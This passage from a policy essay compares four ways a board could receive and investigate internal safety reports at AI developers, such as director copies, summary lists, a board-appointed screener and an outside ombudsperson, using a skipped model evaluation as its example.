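Most of these objections concern the work of sorting and investigating reports. A director can read a one-page report and leave that work to someone else, so a board can get help with reports without relying on management to choose which ones it sees.

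### Four designs in between

A company could copy every safety report to an independent director when it arrives, while compliance staff investigate as usual. In the example, the director would know on 10 February and could immediately ask whether engineers should stop using the model until someone had run the test. The main weakness is reliance on one person, who may be busy or close to the executive, so a second director should receive copies as well. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) sent only certain categories of concern directly to the audit committee. This limits how many reports directors receive, but whoever assigns the category can keep a report from them by choosing the wrong one. Letting the reporter choose the category on the form would solve this, though some complaints would be misdirected.

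A second option is to give directors a list with one line for each report and the right to open any file. Thirty reports would fit on two pages. But whoever writes the lines could plausibly describe the skipped test as "disagreement about evaluation scope, closed." Opening files at random is better at revealing a pattern than at finding a single mistake. If a screener wrongly closed one report out of 30, a director who opened five files at random would have a one-in-six chance of finding it. If the screener wrongly closed three, the director would have about a 43% chance of finding at least one.

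Directors using such a list should therefore open every file that accuses an executive or alleges a breach of the framework. The list could also quote the reporter's first sentence, which would make a misleading description easier to spot. Respondents to the FCA's 2015 consultation suggested that firms contact a sample of whistleblowers to check for mistreatment. A director could do this through the hotline and also ask whether the investigation had dealt with their main point.

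Under the third design, a full-time screener would instead work for the independent directors, who would appoint the screener, set their pay, and alone have the power to dismiss them. The screener would have the time that directors lack and less to fear from the accused executive. US sentencing rules already reward companies that let their compliance officer go straight to the board.

Such a screener's position in the company also matters. In the FCA's consultation, several respondents doubted that staff would trust human resources to keep whistleblowing separate from discipline. Another worried that internal auditors could not credibly audit a channel they helped to run. An AI developer would create the same conflict if its evaluation team screened reports about skipped evaluations. Even a screener who answers to the board can be wrong, so people who report concerns should be able to appeal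 to a director. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy, though adding one would require few resources.

The last option is an ombudsperson outside the company. One respondent told the FCA that the UK should have a whistleblowing ombudsman to rule on cases where people were unhappy with how they had been treated. Such a ruling would help a researcher who had suffered retaliation, but it would come too late to affect the use of an untested model. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted an independent organisation that would hear concerns at the start. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers part of this through Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell the researcher how much the missing test matters, but could not read the company's logs or put the matter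 on a board's agenda.

An ombudsperson with those powers would need a contract with the company. The contract should state what staff may share, because OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about whether the researchers' outside contacts were proper. The ombudsperson would also have to stay independent of the company paying for the service. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a good starting point. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

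For the skipped test, the best arrangement would combine two of these designs. An independent director would get a copy of the concern as soon as it was filed, and a screener who answers to the board would investigate, with outside experts if necessary. The director would not have to judge the science alone, and would know the case existed even if the screener closed it. The board would also need to set a short deadline, perhaps five working days for a first answer, because the quarterly dates in SB 53 and Anthropic's policy could leave engineers using the untested model until the end of June.
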